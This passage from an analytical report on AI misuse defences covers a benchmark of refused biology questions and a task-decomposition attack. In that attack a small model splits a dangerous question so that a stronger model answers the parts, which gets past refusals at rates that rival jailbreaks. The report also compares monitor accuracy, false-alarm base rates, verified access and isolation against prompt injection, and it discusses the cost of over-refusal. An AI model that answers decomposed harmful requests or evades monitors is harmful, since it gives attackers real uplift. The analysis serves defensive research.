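The researchers, mostly at the University of Pennsylvania, therefore built a new set of multiple-choice questions called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). A stateful defence is one that remembers earlier requests. Each question had to be too hard for weak models, refused by safety-trained ones, and answerable by a strong model willing to try. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more dangerous, and three filters then removed most of the results:

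| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writes candidates | 4,800 |
| Three strong, willing models agree on the answer | 4,042 |
| Safety-trained Claude models refuse | 1,227 |
| Weak models answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

According to the paper's appendix, there were 7,500 candidate questions over three rounds, so the share that survived was either about 1% or about 0.7%. All 50 surviving questions are about biology. A separate set of only 15 questions covers cyber security.

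The last filter removed about 96% of the questions that Claude had refused, mostly because weak models could already answer them. Refusing those questions withholds little from anyone who has a weak open-weight model, so a benchmark full of them measures a model's tendency to refuse better than its contribution to harm.

No expert confirmed the answers. The researchers treated agreement among the three strong models as a sign of correctness, and one of those models, GPT-4.1, had written the questions. Still, some evidence suggests that the questions test real knowledge. Across ten models, BSD scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for scores on WMDP's biology questions.

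In the main experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-7B divided each question into parts, a stronger model answered the parts, and Qwen combined the answers. The table gives the percentage of BSD biology questions answered correctly, with an existing way of dividing questions and an improved one:

| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Divided, existing method | Divided, improved method |
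|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

GPT-5's rise from about 1% to between 45% and 51% overstates what an attacker gains. Its direct score is far below random guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. Brown and colleagues instead define uplift as the success rate with the strong model minus the weak model's own success rate:

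uplift = r_divided − r_weak

Qwen alone did about as well as guessing. If each question has four options, as in WMDP, guessing would score about 25%, so GPT-5 added roughly 20 to 26 percentage points. That is still a large gain, since GPT-5 almost never answered the original questions.

Dividing the questions beat jailbreaks by a wide margin only with GPT-5. With the two Claude models, the best jailbreak did about as well. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, so it evidently still treated many of them as suspicious.

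In the earlier work on harmless questions, part of the gain might have come from working in steps. The experiment addresses this doubt. Dividing a question lowered the score on WMDP questions, which the strong models answer without refusing, so the gains on BSD probably came from the strong model's knowledge.

The percentages are less certain than the published margins of about 2 points suggest. Treating the 50 questions as a sample of possible questions gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 7 points. The gains on the cyber questions were smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of those to begin with. BSD shares WMDP's limits as a measure of practical ability.

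### How well monitors recognise divided tasks

Brown and colleagues then tested whether monitors could distinguish the parts of BSD questions from the parts of ordinary WMDP questions. They scored each monitor by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1.

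| Monitor | What it judged | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, no extra training | One request | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on similar examples | One request | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on similar examples | A user's history | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One request | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's history | 0.86 |

Llama Guard is a small model that Meta built to classify text as safe or unsafe. Jailbreaks were easier for it to detect, with an AUC of 0.71 before training and 0.89 after. To assess a user's history, the trained filter first picked out up to 30 of the most suspicious requests, and one of the two models then evaluated them together.

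The best score, 0.86, comes from a larger model, so memory does not explain the whole improvement from 0.60. Reading the history added 0.15 for the large model but only 0.03 for the small one, which suggests that a monitor must be fairly capable to benefit much from the history. The users were also simulated, and even the harmless ones asked about dual-use biology. Real traffic includes many easier cases, such as requests for recipes, but real scientists would look much like the harmless users in this test.

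Monitors can do better when the whole task takes place in one session. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks and 0.99 on prompt injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on prompt injections, barely better than chance. But another AI model wrote the agents' side of the divided tasks and simulated their tools, so real sessions may be harder to judge.

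Pramod and colleagues also asked whether the monitors raised the alarm at the right time, which they define as after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the harm is complete. Every monitor did this poorly on divided tasks. A company can still use a late alarm to ban an account, but not to recover stolen data.

A third approach is to look for harmful activity across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar conversations from different users and calls in a second model when a group accumulates enough suspicious activity. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of simulated cyber attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same rate of false alarms caught 55%. On a more sensitive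 setting, the new monitor caught 85% of attacks with false alarms in 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the standard one caught as many only with false alarms in 9%. The new monitor caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage over the standard monitor narrowed as the share of harmless traffic grew.

### When almost every user is harmless

On a real service, malicious users are probably much rarer than in these tests. Suppose a service has a million users and one in 10,000 is malicious. A monitor that catches 90% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 malicious people and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

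Catching every malicious user would barely help, since 100 correct flags among 10,099 is still just under 1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

| Harmless users wrongly flagged | Number of them | Malicious users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

An AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common malicious users are. The published false-alarm rates are also far from the rate in the bottom row. At 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them.

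The service can reduce false alarms by sending every flagged user to a second monitor. If that monitor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 81 malicious and about 100 harmless users remain flagged, so about 45% of the flags are right. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, because a security researcher wrongly flagged by one monitor will probably be flagged by the next.

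A company's response to a flag should therefore depend on how often its flags are right. If only 1% of flags are right, a flag may justify a closer look, but not a ban. OpenAI takes an intermediate step with GPT-6 Astra, which refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that don't appear directly related to cyber security.

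Anthropic's Fable 5 could pass sensitive questions to an older model instead of answering them. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic put the share of affected sessions at under 5%. That figure includes justified interventions as well as false alarms, but it shows how many people a safeguard can affect when very few of them are malicious.

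### Privacy, and what one company can't see

A monitor can read a user's history only if someone stores it. Forrester reports that Anthropic required all traffic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be retained for 30 days, and warns that governments may also be able to see data kept for safety monitoring. This is a serious drawback for a hospital or law firm with a duty of confidentiality. Anthropic planned to let such customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, with the option introduced in phases from autumn 2026.

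With an inventory like the one in *Magnet*, a company could in principle store less user data by keeping a list of components instead of full conversations. Users might still object to a permanent record showing that they have part of what they would need for a crime they have never considered.

Even complete records cover only one company's service. In the flawed-code experiment, Anthropic would have seen requests for sound programs, while the harmful step happened on an open-weight model that nobody was monitoring, so no improvement in Anthropic's monitors would have revealed it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it acknowledged that combining the model with other tools could create unforeseen risks, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

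Specialist tools widen the gap. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In another study they cite, 23% of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source.

Companies could close part of this gap by sharing what they know. OpenAI is working with others in the industry on a common system for rating jailbreaks. That would help companies agree on how serious a flaw is, but it wouldn't help them detect a person who combines harmless answers from two providers. Finding that person would require matching users across services, which would raise all the privacy problems of one company keeping records, and more. The companies still couldn't see what happens on a private computer.

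### Verified access for sensitive work

A company can also find out who its users are before giving them sensitive abilities. This resembles banning one ability in a minimal unsafe set, except that people with a good reason to use that ability still can. It also spares some of the people most likely to trigger false alarms, such as security professionals, whose normal work looks a lot like an attack.

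The restrictions on everyone else can be severe. In Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company says that its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes three levels of access for those who qualify:

- Defense covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
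- Red Team adds authorised attacks on systems to test their security, and is open only to organisations.
- Specialized has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic vets each member together with the US government.

The benefits for defenders appear large. Partners in an earlier version of the programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic considers this an undercount because it surveyed only some of the partners. The figure doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the partners would have found with ordinary access or whether the vetting keeps malicious people out.

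Verification has drawbacks even for those who pass. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which users accept closer surveillance to get models without their filters. A verified account is also worth stealing, and since June 2026 OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to use stronger account protection.

Governments may also want a say in who gets access. In June 2026, OpenAI limited a new model to approved customers at the request of President Trump, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after a directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, objected that he had seen no risks in Fable that weren't also present in other public models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, restricting one company's model inconveniences defenders, while attackers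 can use other models. The objection is weaker for a model far more capable than the others.

Verified access is less developed in biology. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes that developers filter the most dangerous biological content from training data and refuse it to almost everyone. A second category would be available to verified scientists with institutional oversight. In July 2026 it noted that no such verification was in systematic use for AI biosecurity. Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic has since announced a verification programme for the life sciences.

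### Isolating tools and checking add-ons

Some dangerous combinations can be prevented without judging anyone's intentions. For example, keeping the three permissions of the lethal trifecta separate blocks data theft whether attackers are common or rare, so it has no base-rate problem. However, this isolation limits what every user can do, including those no attacker would target.

Isolation is particularly useful against prompt injection because a monitor has little time to act. In the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues studied, the median gap between an agent's first harmful commitment and the completed harm was two messages for prompt injections and ten for divided tasks.

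A platform could check for dangerous combinations even earlier, when someone installs an add-on, by comparing the add-on's permissions with those of everything already installed. The platform can inspect the complete set of permissions in one place, unlike a user's activity across several companies.

Based on the figures from Wang and colleagues, their scanner would flag about ten of the 45 pairs that ten add-ons form. Roughly two of those would be real risks and eight would be false alarms. That is much better than the monitor that is right less than 1% of the time, mainly because risky pairs of add-ons are much more common than malicious users. But users may soon start dismissing warnings if four out of five are false, so the platform would need a more accurate scanner or a person to review the warnings.

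### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety isn't a property of a model because the model lacks the context to tell malicious requests from innocent ones, as in their phishing example. Making a model more cautious doesn't supply that context, so the model refuses innocent requests without reliably stopping malicious ones.

They apply the same argument to disinformation. In research they cite, misleading but factually true stories increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise a true story accurately, and someone else could add the misleading context. In biology, most of the questions a bioterrorist might ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model guaranteed never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

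Combinations strengthen the case for defences outside the model, such as email scanners. A scanner can check a message whether one model, several models or a person wrote it, so it also works when the parts came from different companies' models or from a model on a private computer.

The main reply is that some harms have no good defence downstream. An email scanner works because every message passes through a point that defenders control, and because it can act before anyone clicks a malicious link. Other harms never pass through such a point, or can't be reversed once they have passed it. If a stalker works out someone's home address from a photo, defenders may have nothing to intercept before the stalker arrives.

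Biological weapons are the most serious case. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of these defences, finds that screening misses some dangerous orders and that no binding system verifies who can buy DNA or use the relevant models. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but has no means of checking that countries comply. The review adds that biological materials are far harder to track than the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons.

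Narayanan and Kapoor point to other obstacles in biology, such as obtaining materials and growing cells without becoming infected. These obstacles protect people, but nobody designed them as defences, and nobody can strengthen them when models improve. A reader's comment on the essay suggests measures that society could strengthen, such as better ventilation in buildings, which would be worth having for natural diseases alone. These measures would make an outbreak less severe but not prevent an attack.

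Restrictions on the model are worth more where downstream defences are this weak, even though limiting what a model reveals provably makes it less useful where harmful and legitimate knowledge overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that downstream defences also "impose a great cost on the rest of society"; for example, everyone must now question whether a video is real. They argue that developers, who profit from the beneficial uses, have a moral duty to bear some of this burden, but that no legal tool exists to make them. As a first step, they propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.
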